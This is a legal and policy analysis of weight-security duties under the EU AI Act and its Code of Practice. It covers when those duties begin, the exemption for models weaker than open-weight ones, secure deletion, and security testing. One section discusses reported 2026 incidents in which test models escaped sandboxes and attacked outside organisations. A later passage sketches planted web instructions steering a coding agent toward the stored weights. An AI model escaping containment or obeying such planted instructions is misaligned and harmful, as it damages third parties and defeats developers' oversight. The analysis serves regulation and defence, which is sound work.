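OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), published in May, serves as the public summary of the company's Framework under the Code. It sets three capability tiers each for cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and loss of control, but its single list of security measures is not divided by tier. Readers therefore can't tell how security would change if a model moved from the second tier to the third. The full document sent to the AI Office has to outline this.

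OpenAI's separate *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards before deployment for models at its "High" level, and also during development for those at "Critical". Waiting until deployment makes sense for misuse by customers but less so for theft, because a thief can take a model that the company has never released. In August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting this framework.

Anthropic likewise separates its voluntary policy from its legal compliance. It comprehensively rewrote its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, adding published safety goals and reports that quantify risk across its deployed models, and the policy reached version 3.3 in May (Anthropic, 2026). For regulators, Anthropic uses a Frontier Compliance Framework, which sets capability tiers and describes how it protects model weights.

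### Whether flexibility lets providers grade themselves

The main objection to this flexibility is that the company defines the tiers, runs the tests, picks the replacement measures and judges whether they work. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a member of the research organisation GovAI, welcomes the higher security level but criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement with little outside accountability. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* similarly finds it very unclear what level of assurance would be enough for safeguards against misuse.

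Anthropic loosened its own ASL-3 security standard in May 2025, the month it activated its ASL-3 protections. It amended a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders from the attackers the standard covers. Until then, it had expressly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. There may be good technical reasons for the change, since such insiders are very hard to stop. But a Signatory could not narrow its duties under the Code in the same way, because the definition of insider threats in the Code's glossary has no upper limit on skill.

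Defenders of flexibility reply that a fixed list would soon be out of date. Anthropic argues against locking in technical approaches "that may not make sense over time" and prefers standards that change as companies agree on better practices. A list fixed in 2024, for example, might have left out confidential computing, which RAND considered unready at the time. Flexible standards can also become stricter, as Google's did when it moved from SL2 to level 2+.

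A rule can set a measurable result without prescribing the method. The Code could require, for example, that no single person can copy the weights, or that sending them out through any permitted connection would take at least a year. Neither requirement depends on a particular product, and an outside tester could check both. The Code's objectives mostly lack such figures, so the AI Office has to judge from each company's explanation whether "prevention" or "reduction" has gone far enough. It can identify the weakest company by comparing reports from the few that have systemic-risk models, but all of them may be too weak.

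## Models still in training or internal testing

A provider sends the AI Office its Model Report when it places a model on the market, but the weights exist well before then. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a legal analysis from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it. Commitment 6 of the Code requires protection "along the entire model lifecycle", which seems to include those months. However, the AI Act does not cover research, testing and development before a model reaches the market.

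### The argument that the duty starts with training

1. Under recital 114 of the Act, providers of systemic-risk models should take appropriate measures along the model's entire lifecycle. Recital 115 applies this to cybersecurity, "if appropriate".
2. The lifecycle begins at the start of the large pre-training run, which builds a model's general capabilities, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025).
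3. The Act already imposes some duties before release. For example, a provider must notify the Commission once it knows that training will pass the threshold of 10^25 operations.
4. Theft is as harmful before release as after it.
5. A provider must therefore protect the weights from the start of the large pre-training run.

The point about harm is hard to dispute. An early theft may even be worse, because a copy taken during training may not yet refuse dangerous requests. Early theft also largely defeats the purpose of holding back a model that final tests show is too dangerous to release.

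The wording of Article 55 supports the argument less strongly. Article 55(1)(b) requires providers to mitigate risks that may stem from a model's "development", but Article 55(1)(d), on cybersecurity, doesn't contain that word. A provider could argue that the legislators left it out on purpose. The Commission could reply that Article 55(1)(b) also covers the sources of systemic risk, and that the Code lists vulnerability to theft and poor infrastructure security among those sources. On that reading, weak protection during training could breach the duty to mitigate risk, even if the cybersecurity duty did not yet apply.

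### The argument that the duty starts at release

1. Under Article 2(8), the Act does not apply to research, testing or development activity on a model before its placing on the market or putting into service.
2. Training a model and testing it internally are activities of this kind.
3. Article 3(63) also leaves models used for research, development or prototyping before market placement out of the definition of a general-purpose AI model.
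4. Article 55 binds only providers of general-purpose models, and a company becomes a provider by placing one on the market.
5. The security duty therefore starts when the model reaches the market.

This argument relies on the Act's articles, while the lifecycle wording comes from its recitals. As Pistillo points out, the Court of Justice allows a recital to help interpret a provision but not to override it. The Code cannot extend the Act either, and the Code's glossary gives the Act's definitions priority over any competing interpretation.

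Several of the Act's articles make little sense unless it has some effect before a model's release. Article 52 requires notification during or even before training, and Article 55(1)(b) mentions development. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a set of answers published before the Code was final, concludes that some duties, including the duty to assess and mitigate systemic risk, apply during the development of models intended for the market.

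One way to reconcile the texts is to read the Act as covering a model only once it is placed on the market, and to use the lifecycle wording to determine how far back the duty then reaches. A company that released a model would be accountable for how it had protected the weights during training. The drawback is that a company that lost its weights during training and then cancelled the release would not have breached any duty.

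### What the start date changes

Suppose a company plans a 100-day training run that will use 3 × 10^25 operations at a steady rate. Its staff in Paris begin using the finished model on day 110, and customers get access on day 160.

| Possible start of the duty | Day | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the large pre-training run | 1 | Lifecycle wording, as the Commission interprets it |
| Training passes 10^25 operations | 34 | Article 51, which presumes high-impact capabilities from this point |
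| First internal use in the EU | 110 | Recital 97, on models that a company builds into its own systems |
| Release to customers | 160 | Articles 2(8) and 3(63), read strictly |

The difference between day 1 and day 34 matters little, because the weights start out as more or less random numbers and the Code lets a provider phase in security as capabilities grow. The difference between day 34 and day 160 matters much more, since for the last 60 of those days the company has a finished model that could be stolen, even though nobody outside the company can use it.

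The European Commission narrows this gap by defining "model" broadly. Its guidelines treat everything a provider develops from one large pre-training run as the same model, both before and after market placement. If a company has released one version and is training a stronger one from the same base, the model is already on the market. Article 2(8) would therefore no longer exclude the new version, even though nobody outside the company has used it. Only a model from a new pre-training run would clearly be excluded.

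Signatories have less room to argue that their commitments exclude models still in training. Recital (a) of the Code expressly includes development before market placement, and Measure 4.2 allows a Signatory to continue development only if the risks are acceptable. A Signatory that left its weights unprotected during training would depart from the Code, but the Commission would still have to show a breach of the Act to fine it.

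For a model that the company intends to release in the EU, the better reading is that the security duty applies during training, because this fits the notification rule and the duty's purpose. A court could still reject this reading, since Article 2(8) is an explicit exclusion and the lifecycle wording is not in the articles.

### The test escapes of 2026

OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that the models behind the Hugging Face breach had broken out of a test environment. Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had reached the internet during tests and attacked three outside organisations, as Stanciuc reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026).

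These incidents show that a model can do serious harm before its developer releases it. They are weaker evidence about theft, because an agent can attack another company while its own weights stay on the developer's servers. Commitment 6 concerns risks from "unauthorised releases, unauthorised access, and/or model theft", and none of these terms clearly describes such an escape:

- **Release.** The agent acts in the outside world without permission, but nobody outside obtains the model and the developer can still shut it down.
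- **Access.** The victim suffers unauthorised access to its own systems, whereas Commitment 6 protects the Signatory's models and infrastructure.
- **Theft.** The agent has neither opened nor moved its stored weights, so this is not self-exfiltration either.

Commitment 6 is therefore probably not meant to prevent an escape that does not touch the weights. Such an escape may still reveal a breach of the commitment, which requires adequate protection whether or not anyone has stolen anything. Appendix 4.4 lists sandboxes as the measure against self-exfiltration, and an escape shows that a sandbox failed. Investigators would need to find out whether the agent could also have reached the weights, and whether the connection it used could have carried them out. If the weights were on a separate network and the agent had no password for it, the company's protection against theft may have been adequate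 even though its test environment was not.

Other commitments fit such an escape better. The Code requires every Signatory to assess risks including loss of control and large-scale cyberattacks (Samwald et al.). It lists a model's access to tools and the level of human oversight among the possible sources of risk. A provider that tested a capable hacking model in a poorly isolated environment may have misjudged those risks under Commitments 2 to 4, or lacked sufficient safety mitigations under Commitment 5.

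| Event during a test | Commitments most directly concerned |
|---|---|
| An agent attacks an outside company and the weights stay in place | 2 to 5 (risk assessment and safety), 9 (incident reporting) |
| An agent reads its own stored weights without permission but sends nothing out | 6 (security), 9 |
| An agent copies its weights to an outside server | 6, 9 |
| An intruder uses an opening that the agent made to reach the weights | 6, 9 |

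Commitment 9 applies in every row because Measure 9.3 covers cyberattacks as well as exfiltration. The five-day reporting deadline therefore also applies when a Signatory's model carries out a serious attack on someone else. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach to the AI Office. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue that the Act made this incident reportable but might not make future ones reportable.

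The choice of commitment also affects the dispute about timing, because the word "development" in Article 55(1)(b) can support a case about risk assessment but not one about cybersecurity.

### The Commission's requests and possible proceedings

Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), as summarised in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). These followed a more general round of requests to AI providers in August. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, described the formal requests in October without naming the two companies. She said the requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. The security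 questions include whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or slip to January. According to Stanciuc, the Commission also wanted to know whether the breaches had affected EU-based organisations. A spokesperson said the Commission had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. As of 6 December, it had not announced formal proceedings.

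Some lawyers doubt that the Act covers these incidents, because both happened during tests. Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, argues that the OpenAI model was for internal research and that the company never planned to release it. If so, the Commission could not rely on its view that some duties cover models *intended* for the market. The commentary calls this a structural gap in a law that takes release as its starting point.

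The people who spoke to Bloomberg suggested that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission would then not have to show that anyone endangered the weights, but it would still have to deal with Article 2(8). It would have a better answer to that article if the models came from a pre-training run that had already produced a released version. According to the same commentary, developers rarely train frontier models from scratch and mostly upgrade existing ones, so many test models may well come from such runs.

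The Commission might also cite the last part of Article 2(8), under which the exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The attacks did reach real companies, but Article 3(57) defines such testing as a trial of an AI system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation, and an accidental escape from a simulation does not easily fit that definition. OpenAI could add that its breach came before 2 August 2026, when the Commission's enforcement powers began, although the duties already applied.

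### A model used only to build other models

A company's most valuable file may be a model it never intends to sell. For example, if a model writes training code and produces much of the training data for the company's next commercial model, a thief could use it to build further models.

A model used internally could fall under the Act through Recital 97. If a provider integrates its own model into its own AI system and puts that system into service, the model should count as placed on the market. Under Article 3(11), putting a system into service includes supplying it for the provider's own use in the EU. A model needs tools and other software to write and run code, so it will normally be part of a system. On this reading, which Pistillo sets out in detail, a company places its model on the market when its staff in the EU start using it for work.

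The recital makes an exception for purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to third parties and do not affect people's rights. Producing the training data for a commercial model seems essential to providing that model. The European Commission also interprets the recital as excluding all systemic-risk models from this exception.

The main weakness is again that the argument relies on a recital. Article 2(1)(a) covers companies that put AI *systems* into service, but for general-purpose *models* it mentions only placing them on the market. Using a model in one's own offices is not "supply" on a market in any ordinary sense. Legislators can also cover internal use explicitly, as California did in SB 53. Pistillo replies that a strict reading would perversely apply the Act to internal systems built on simple models but not to those built on the most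 capable ones. That is a good reason to prefer the broader reading where the text allows it, but Pistillo accepts that the question remains open.

The company might instead rely on Article 2(6), which excludes models built and used only for scientific research and development. This exception is narrow. Recital 25 distinguishes scientific research from product-oriented research, and building the next commercial model is product-oriented. Pistillo compares the exception with REACH, the EU's chemicals law, which limits scientific research to controlled conditions and less than one tonne of a substance a year. Training a frontier model for sale is closer to full-scale production than to a laboratory experiment. The company could cite recital 159 of the GDPR, which interprets scientific research broadly enough to include privately funded technological development, but it would still have to show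 that research was the model's only purpose.

Location could also matter. If only staff in San Francisco use the model, the company does not put it into service for its own use in the EU. The Commission would then have to rely on its guidelines, which count a model as placed on the market if a company uses it for internal processes essential to a product for third parties. That reading is far from the ordinary meaning of "placed on the market", and a court might not accept it for a model that nobody in Europe has used.

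Even then, the security duty for the commercial model would partly protect the internal one. If the internal model can change the commercial model's weights or training code, an intruder who controls the internal model can sabotage the commercial one, so the provider has to secure both. The two may also count as one model if the provider developed the commercial version from the same pre-training run.

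The AI Office may also learn of the internal model from the Model Report on a commercial model. Under Measure 7.3, that report must describe, but only at a high level, how the company plans to develop the commercial model over the next six months, including by using other AI models. The description need not cover how the company protects the internal model's weights.

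## The exemption for weaker models and the end of the duty at open release

Commitment 6 of the Code contains two rules that can free a provider from all of Appendix 4. A model is exempt if its capabilities are "inferior to the capabilities of at least one model" whose weights anyone can download. For any other model, Samwald and colleagues wrote, the security measures continue until the weights are "made publicly available for download or securely deleted". The best open-weight models are now only months behind the best closed ones, so a provider may qualify for the exemption soon after launching a model.

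### Why the Code exempts weaker models

The Code gives no reasons for the exemption, but the argument is probably this:

1. Commitment 6 exists to limit the systemic risk from theft, unauthorised access and unauthorised release.
2. Anyone can already download a more capable model.
3. A thief who takes the weaker model therefore gains no new ability to cause harm.
4. Protecting the weaker model therefore does nothing to reduce systemic risk.

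The same reasoning explains why the duty ends at publication, since nobody needs to steal a file that is free.

Step 3 is true only if the open model is better at everything the thief wants to do. It also leaves out cost. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the UK's AI Security Institute, estimates that one long simulated cyberattack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 but $1.19 with the open model DeepSeek V4-Pro. These are list prices, and a thief would pay only for computing. But a slightly weaker model that was 70 times cheaper to run could be more useful for attacking thousands of targets. The Code lists scalability separately from capabilities as a source of systemic risk, but the exemption mentions only capabilities.

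Step 4 does not account for sabotage. An exempt model may have millions of users, and an intruder who can change its weights could implant a backdoor in a service they rely on, even if a better open model is available elsewhere. The drafters could reply that systemic risk has to be specific to high-impact capabilities, which an outdated model may no longer have. That answers the legal objection, but the provider still has good reason to protect such a model against tampering.

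### What "inferior" means

The Code's glossary says that in comparisons of this kind, "model" means a single version. A provider therefore has to compare each of its versions separately, so a small version may be exempt while the flagship is not. The provider also cannot combine the strengths of several open models. If one open model is better at hacking and another at biology, a closed model that falls between them in both areas is not exempt, even though a thief could download both open models.

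The glossary also defines "model" as a systemic-risk model, which could disqualify many open models from the comparison. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates that training the open model Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10^24 operations, below the Act's threshold of 10^25. Claude 3.7 Sonnet took an estimated 3.3 × 10^25 but scores lower on Epoch's general index (142 against Kimi K2.5's 148). Read literally, the definition prevents Kimi K2.5 from exempting Claude 3.7 Sonnet unless Kimi K2.5 counts as a systemic-risk model on some other ground. This makes little sense, because the computing used to train a free alternative doesn't matter to a thief. Still, a provider that bases its exemption on an open model below the threshold is relying on the Code's purpose against its wording.

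The Code doesn't specify a benchmark or which capabilities count. The most sensible reading is that one open model must be better at every capability that matters for systemic risk. The Code already lists 14 such capabilities, including offensive hacking, weapons development, manipulation and automating AI research. Comparing overall scores would be simpler, but an average can hide a dangerous strength. Requiring the open model to be better at everything would make the exemption almost useless, because a closed model could be denied it for being better at writing poetry.

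The Code's test for "similarly safe or safer" models is much more precise than the exemption's, since it requires scores no higher than the reference model's for each risk and adds a safety margin for uncertainty. A looser test for the exemption would be odd, because the exemption removes a whole commitment, while "similarly safe" status only reduces some duties. A provider could still argue that the drafters meant the exemption to be looser, since they left these requirements out of it. The exemption is stricter in one respect, because a model that only equals an open one is not inferior to it and so does not qualify.

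When two models' scores are close, measurement error can make it unclear which model is weaker. On Epoch's index, the open model Kimi K2.6 scores 151.6 (uncertainty range 148.4 to 159.3) and GPT-5 scores 150.0 (146.4 to 157.6). These ranges largely overlap, so nobody could confidently call GPT-5 inferior on this evidence.

The comparison between two models can depend on the test, even for a single capability. AISI found that the open model GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 on short hacking tasks. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 but then stalled, finishing about level with the older Opus 4.5. A provider that used only the short tasks would make its model look easier to replace than it is.

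### A closed model that is better at hacking

The Chinese developer Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company had removed material about cyberattacks from the training data. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, the released model solved 81% of the tasks, and a version trained with that material left in solved 90.5%. DeepSeek's open V4.1-Flash solved 85.7%.

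Suppose a company has a closed model that solves 84% of these tasks. In every other respect it is slightly weaker than Kimi K3.1 Pro and slightly stronger than V4.1-Flash. (The closed model and the rankings outside hacking are invented.)

| Reading of "inferior" | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Lower overall score than one open model | Exempt | Kimi has the higher overall score |
| Weaker than one open model at everything relevant to systemic risk | Covered | Kimi is worse at hacking, and V4.1-Flash is worse at the rest |
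| Weaker than the best open model for each risk | Exempt | V4.1-Flash is better at hacking, and Kimi is better at the rest |

The middle reading fits the words "at least one model" best. It may be slightly too strict here, since a thief could use V4.1-Flash for hacking instead. But if the closed model solved 88% of the tasks, it would be better at hacking than either open model, and only the overall-score reading would leave it unprotected.

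A model with a high overall score can be much weaker at hacking. Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, was only 95 days behind the best closed models on a general index at its release (Raschka (2026), *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*). But it scored 32.2% in a British and American government assessment of hacking ability, while top US models averaged 76.2% (Shen (2026), *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). One benchmark in that assessment tests whether a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack (NIST (2026), *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*).

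Under the overall-score reading, Moonshot's release of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November would also have freed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon from Commitment 6 the same day. In October, the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave Kimi K3.1 Pro 55 points on its Intelligence Index, according to Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*. The other three models each had 53. Yet none of the ten tests listed in Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* is specifically about hacking or weapons, and Moonshot says that its model is behind the best closed models at hacking.

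The choice of index would matter too, because a provider that could choose its own index could often get the result it wanted. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that GPT-6 Astra shared first place with Claude Opus 5.5 on Epoch AI's general index that month.

An exempt version can also lose its exemption when the provider trains it further. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as Kimi K3 with much more training. The extra training raised the score on Moonshot's exploit test from 33.3% to 81%, even without the cyberattack material. Providers should therefore repeat the comparison after every substantial round of training.

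### How long a frontier model stays covered

Estimates of the gap between open and closed models differ because they measure different things. Raschka uses a general index and counts the days since a closed model first reached the open model's score. AISI measures hacking ability, and so does *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Barry for Epoch AI. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models?* compares results on public benchmarks and private ones, whose questions developers cannot see.

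| What is measured | Source | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, best open model, 4 November 2026 | Raschka | 64 days |
| General ability, average from January to May 2026 | Epoch AI | 4 months |
| Hacking, mid-2026 | AISI | 4 to 7 months |
| Hacking, October 2026 | Barry | 6 to 7 months |
| Various abilities, public benchmarks | *How far behind are open models?* | 4 to 6 months |
| Various abilities, private benchmarks | *How far behind are open models?* | 8 to 10 months |

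Judged by overall scores, a new frontier model would stay covered for roughly two to six months after release, the range Raschka gives for several flagship open models. If hacking were the deciding capability, the period would be about four to seven months. Results on private benchmarks suggest that even the hacking estimate may be too short, perhaps because developers tune their models to public tests. The company must also protect the weights before release, so if it finishes training three months before then, the total is about five to nine months on overall scores, or seven to ten on hacking.

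These are estimates of when an open model catches up, but the exemption requires it to be ahead. The gap also grows between open releases. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights and 93 days behind on 3 December, because no stronger open model had appeared since.

If one open model has to be better at every dangerous capability, coverage could last much longer. Moonshot said it aims not to release open weights that extend the "absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026). In October, China also proposed export controls on some AI hacking technology. If all leading open developers held back in this way, a closed model with exceptional hacking ability might stay covered for years after open models overtook it at everything else.

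A provider has little control over when its model becomes exempt. On Raschka's index, Claude Fable 5.1 was the first closed model to reach Kimi K3.1 Pro's score, so every closed model released before it scored lower. If the exemption is read as comparing overall scores, Moonshot's release of Kimi would have exempted all of those earlier models, whichever company made them, including Claude Fable 5, which was then about five months old. Fable 5.1 would have stayed covered because it at least equalled Kimi on this index, but it would have been exempt on the Intelligence Index, which the same firm publishes.

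The Code's exemption requires a model whose weights the public can download, so an announcement is not enough. Customers could use Kimi K3.1 Pro online from 23 October, but nobody outside Moonshot could download it until the company released the weights. Licence terms probably don't matter, because they govern what people may do with the weights, not whether the public can download them. A model still counts as public if downloaders must fill in a form that approves everyone automatically, but not if only vetted researchers can download it.

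### Stolen weights posted online

In March 2023, someone posted the weights of Meta's first LLaMA model online for anyone to download, although Meta was sharing them only with approved researchers. A similar leak of a frontier model today would raise two questions under Commitment 6.

One question is whether a leak of a model's weights exempts weaker models. The exemption covers weights that "are publicly available for download" and doesn't specify who must have published them or whether they needed permission. The leak should count if the model is easy to find and will clearly remain so, because a thief then gains nothing by stealing a weaker one, but it should not count if the download link works only for an afternoon. Even if the leak counts, a competitor may have no lawful way to test the stolen weights and show that its own model is inferior.

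The other question is whether the leak ends the duty to protect the leaked model. The better reading is that only publication by the provider, or with its permission, ends the duty. The Code says "made publicly available" without saying by whom, so a company could argue that its duty ended when the thief uploaded the file. But a company could then be released from the duty because it had failed to meet it. The Code's Measures on external evaluators and staged access also use almost the same phrase for something the Signatory does, and Commitment 6 exists partly to prevent "unauthorised releases".

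The leaked model would not become exempt either, since it is not inferior to its own copy. But the company's weaker models might become exempt, as might its competitors', and the Code would then no longer require the companies to protect them. The leak would not excuse any earlier breach of the Code, and the company would still have to report the theft.

Continued protection also has some practical value. The public copy may be compressed or incomplete, and the company may hold stronger versions in the same storage. The measures against tampering still protect customers who use the official service.

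### Private versions of a published model

A company that publishes the ordinary version of a model must still protect any private testing version that refuses few or no requests, because the duty lasts until that version's own weights are public.

How much this matters depends on how the two versions differ. If they differ only in refusal training, stealing the private version would mainly save a thief some time, because people with access to the weights can often easily reverse such training, as AISI notes. The private version still wouldn't be exempt, since it is at least as capable as the published one.

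Theft of Moonshot's version that solved 90.5% of the exploit tasks would be more serious, because the thief would get the hacking ability that Moonshot deliberately kept out of the public release. Moonshot has not signed the Code, but a Signatory with such a version would have to protect it fully or delete it after the comparison.

A third party can also change the baseline. If someone retrained Kimi K3.1 Pro on hacking and published the result, closed models that were not exempt when compared with the original could become exempt.

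### What secure deletion would require

The Code doesn't define secure deletion either. Withdrawing a model from sale is clearly not enough, and neither is ordinary file deletion, which usually removes only the computer's record of where the data is. The data stays on the disk until something overwrites it, and recovery software can often find it.

Overwriting works on traditional hard disks but is less reliable on solid-state drives, which spread data across spare areas that ordinary software cannot reach. Companies can instead use the drive's own erase function or physically destroy it. If the weights have always been encrypted, companies can also use cryptographic erasure, which means destroying every copy of the key so that the encrypted weights become unreadable. This fails if anyone saved an unencrypted copy or a spare key.

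Finding all the copies of a large model is probably harder than erasing them. The company would have to check every copy in its registry, including those at cloud hosts and customers' sites. It should ask hosts and customers for written confirmation of deletion and keep a record of what it deleted and when. The duty continues for any copy the company misses, such as a forgotten backup it finds a year later.

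Many companies will prefer to keep old models for research or in case customers need them again. They then have to protect the weights until a more capable open model is released, which will usually happen before anyone decides to delete the old weights.

### The AI Act has no such exemption

Article 55(1)(d) requires adequate protection for every systemic-risk model, with no exception for those weaker than an open model. A Signatory could therefore comply fully with the Code and still breach the Act by leaving an exempt model unsecured.

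The Signatory would have a reasonable defence, since the Commission and the AI Board found the Code adequate with the exemption in it. But they did not approve any particular Signatory's claim that its model is inferior. Their approval would be of little help if the Signatory had compared only overall scores and its model turned out to be unusually good at hacking.

Adequate security for a weak model is probably close to ordinary good security, such as controlled access, prompt software updates and checks that nobody has altered the weights. The provider should also record which versions it compared, on which tests, and how large the differences were. The Code requires a provider that calls its model "similarly safe" to justify this in the Model Report, but does not expressly require a justification for the exemption from Commitment 6. The AI Office may therefore learn the provider's reasons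 only if it asks for the records. The other commitments still apply, including those on safety mitigations and incident reporting.

Article 55(1)(d) doesn't say that the duty ends at publication either. Publication removes any reason to keep the weights secret, but the official download is still worth protecting because an intruder who replaced the file with a backdoored copy could reach everyone who downloaded it afterwards. A provider can reduce this risk by controlling who may change the file and publishing its digital fingerprint somewhere else, so that users can check what they received.

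### Objections to the two rules

Once a company publishes a model's weights, it no longer has to pay to protect them, so critics could say the Code rewards companies for publishing dangerous models. The Code limits this incentive by letting a Signatory publish only if it has found the systemic risks acceptable under Commitment 4. This is harder to show for open weights, because safety mitigations must take account of how the provider releases the model (Measure 5.1) and, as AISI points out, a developer that publishes weights permanently loses the ability to monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model. The financial incentive is also weak for a flagship model, since publishing it would usually cost far more in lost sales than it saved on security. The incentive is stronger for an ageing model that earns little, but publishing such a model does less harm.

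A more serious problem is that the company publishing the model may not be a Signatory. Moonshot never agreed to the Code's test of acceptable risk, yet its releases can determine when Signatories may stop protecting their own models. Defenders of the exemption can argue that once a dangerous model is public, guarding a weaker one cannot undo the harm. That argument is convincing only if "inferior" means weaker in every dangerous capability, rather than lower in average score.

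The moving baseline also makes planning difficult. A company may hesitate to spend two years building strong security if each model needs it for less than one. The investment usually remains useful, though, because the company will have a newer model that is still covered, often on the same servers and under the same administrators. The exemption is most useful for old copies in separate storage and for companies that have stopped competing at the frontier.

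The weights of an exempt model can still reveal training methods worth stealing. If an open competitor overtakes the model after two months, those methods are probably close to the current best, and a well-funded thief might use them to build a stronger model. Commitment 6 hardly covers training methods as such, so it gives little basis for requiring a company to protect them. The company has commercial reasons to keep them secret, but those reasons may not lead it to spend as much on security as the wider risk would justify.

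## Testing security and proving it to the AI Office

Appendix 4.5 requires Signatories to "obtain assurance" that their defences meet the Security Goal, because a provider can install every control in the Code and still not know whether a thief could get past them. The appendix sets seven objectives, and Samwald and colleagues list one measure for each.

### What each method finds

| Listed measure | Failure it can reveal | What it tends to miss |
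|---|---|---|
| Regular security reviews by an independent external party | Design mistakes that the company's own engineers share | Faults that appear after the review |
| Frequent red-teaming (simulated attacks) of network and physical access | Small faults that together open a route to the weights | Routes the testers had no time or permission to try |
| Bug bounties for public-facing systems | Flaws that anyone on the internet could exploit | Most internal systems |
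| Periodic integrity testing of staff | Rules that people ignore in practice | A patient spy who follows the rules |
| A secure channel for outsiders to report problems | Faults that customers or researchers come across | Faults that nobody outside notices or dares to report |
| Detection tools on all networks and devices | An intrusion in progress | Insiders who use only permissions they already have |
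| A security team that handles alerts and breaches | Slow or confused responses | Attacks that trigger no alert |

External reviewers check whether the designs, settings and code match what the company believes it has built. A red team tries to break in. For example, it might persuade the help desk to reset a password, use the new login to find a forgotten server, and see how close it can get to the weights from there. The objective also covers physical access, so testers should try to enter a data centre with a borrowed badge, or leave a device there to see whether the next inspection finds it.

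Bug bounties bring in many more testers, but mostly honest ones. OpenAI raised its top reward from $20,000 to $100,000 in March 2025, which is still only a fifth of RAND's illustrative price for a way to run code through the Chrome browser. Someone willing to sell a vulnerability to criminals may therefore earn more from them than from the bounty.

The reporting channel has to be secure because a good report explains how to break in. The Code doesn't require the company to promise not to sue people who report flaws. Without that promise, a researcher who has opened an exposed folder of model weights may decide not to report it.

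Integrity tests can show whether the second person who must approve copying the weights reads the request or just clicks "yes". Under European law, collecting these results by team carries much less legal risk than collecting them by individual.

The Code lets a company install endpoint detection and response (EDR) software, an intrusion detection system (IDS), or both. EDR software runs on each computer, while an IDS usually monitors the traffic between computers. The listed measure for the security team mentions only EDR alerts, but a company that relied on an IDS would also have to monitor IDS alerts to respond in time.

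EDR software also creates a risk, because it has extensive rights on every machine where it runs. In July 2024 a faulty update to CrowdStrike's EDR software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. A provider may reasonably keep such software off the servers that hold its model weights and monitor those servers' network traffic instead.

### Testing the network and testing the model

Article 55(1)(a) of the AI Act separately requires adversarial testing of the model. Those testers try to get dangerous answers or behaviour out of it, for example with jailbreaks. People call both activities "red-teaming", which causes confusion. Booth and Woolslayer, in *The EU's GPAI Code of Practice Highlights A Security-Centered Approach to AI*, present the Code's "frequent red-teaming" as a way of uncovering weaknesses in models, but the measure in Appendix 4.5 validates network and physical access.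 (Their employer, HackerOne, sells red-teaming and runs bug bounties.)

A company that tries thousands of jailbreaks a week may never have checked whether someone with a stolen laptop could access its model weights. Security testing also requires different expertise from model evaluation, since a biologist who can evaluate a model for biological risk may not know how to break into a network. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most model evaluations but sets no minimum for a security exercise.

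The two kinds of test can overlap when a company uses AI agents internally. Suppose testers plant instructions on a web page, and the company's coding agent follows them and tries to get into the system where the model's weights are stored. The test shows that the model can be made to follow an outsider's instructions, and it shows whether the network stopped the attempt. The company can use the exercise for both duties if it records both results.

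### Who decides whether outsiders are needed

The objective for external reviews is "independent external validation of security mitigation effectiveness if internal expertise is inadequate". The provider judges whether its own expertise is adequate, and the Code gives no test for this. If the provider decides that it is, the objective doesn't apply, so the provider isn't replacing a listed measure and doesn't have to give a specific justification.

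By contrast, Appendix 3.5 requires qualified independent outsiders to help evaluate a model's systemic risks unless the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, or the provider has searched properly and found nobody. A provider that found nobody must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable, and must explain in the Model Report why no outsider was involved.

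There are some good reasons for the difference. An outside evaluator can learn a lot by sending questions to a model, but a security reviewer needs network plans and lists of known vulnerabilities, which would be very useful to a thief. Each additional person who has them is someone the thief could bribe or hack. Some providers also have security teams that few consultancies could match.

But the condition in Appendix 4.5 covers only expertise, not independence. A skilled team may overlook weaknesses in a system it designed, or hesitate to tell the chief executive that a launch has to wait. Internal staff are also badly placed to validate defences against senior insiders, who may include their own managers. The EU requires outside testers in banking despite the secrecy argument. Under the Digital Operational Resilience Act, financial institutions selected by supervisors must undergo simulated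 attacks on live systems at least every three years, and banks classed as significant may use only external testers.

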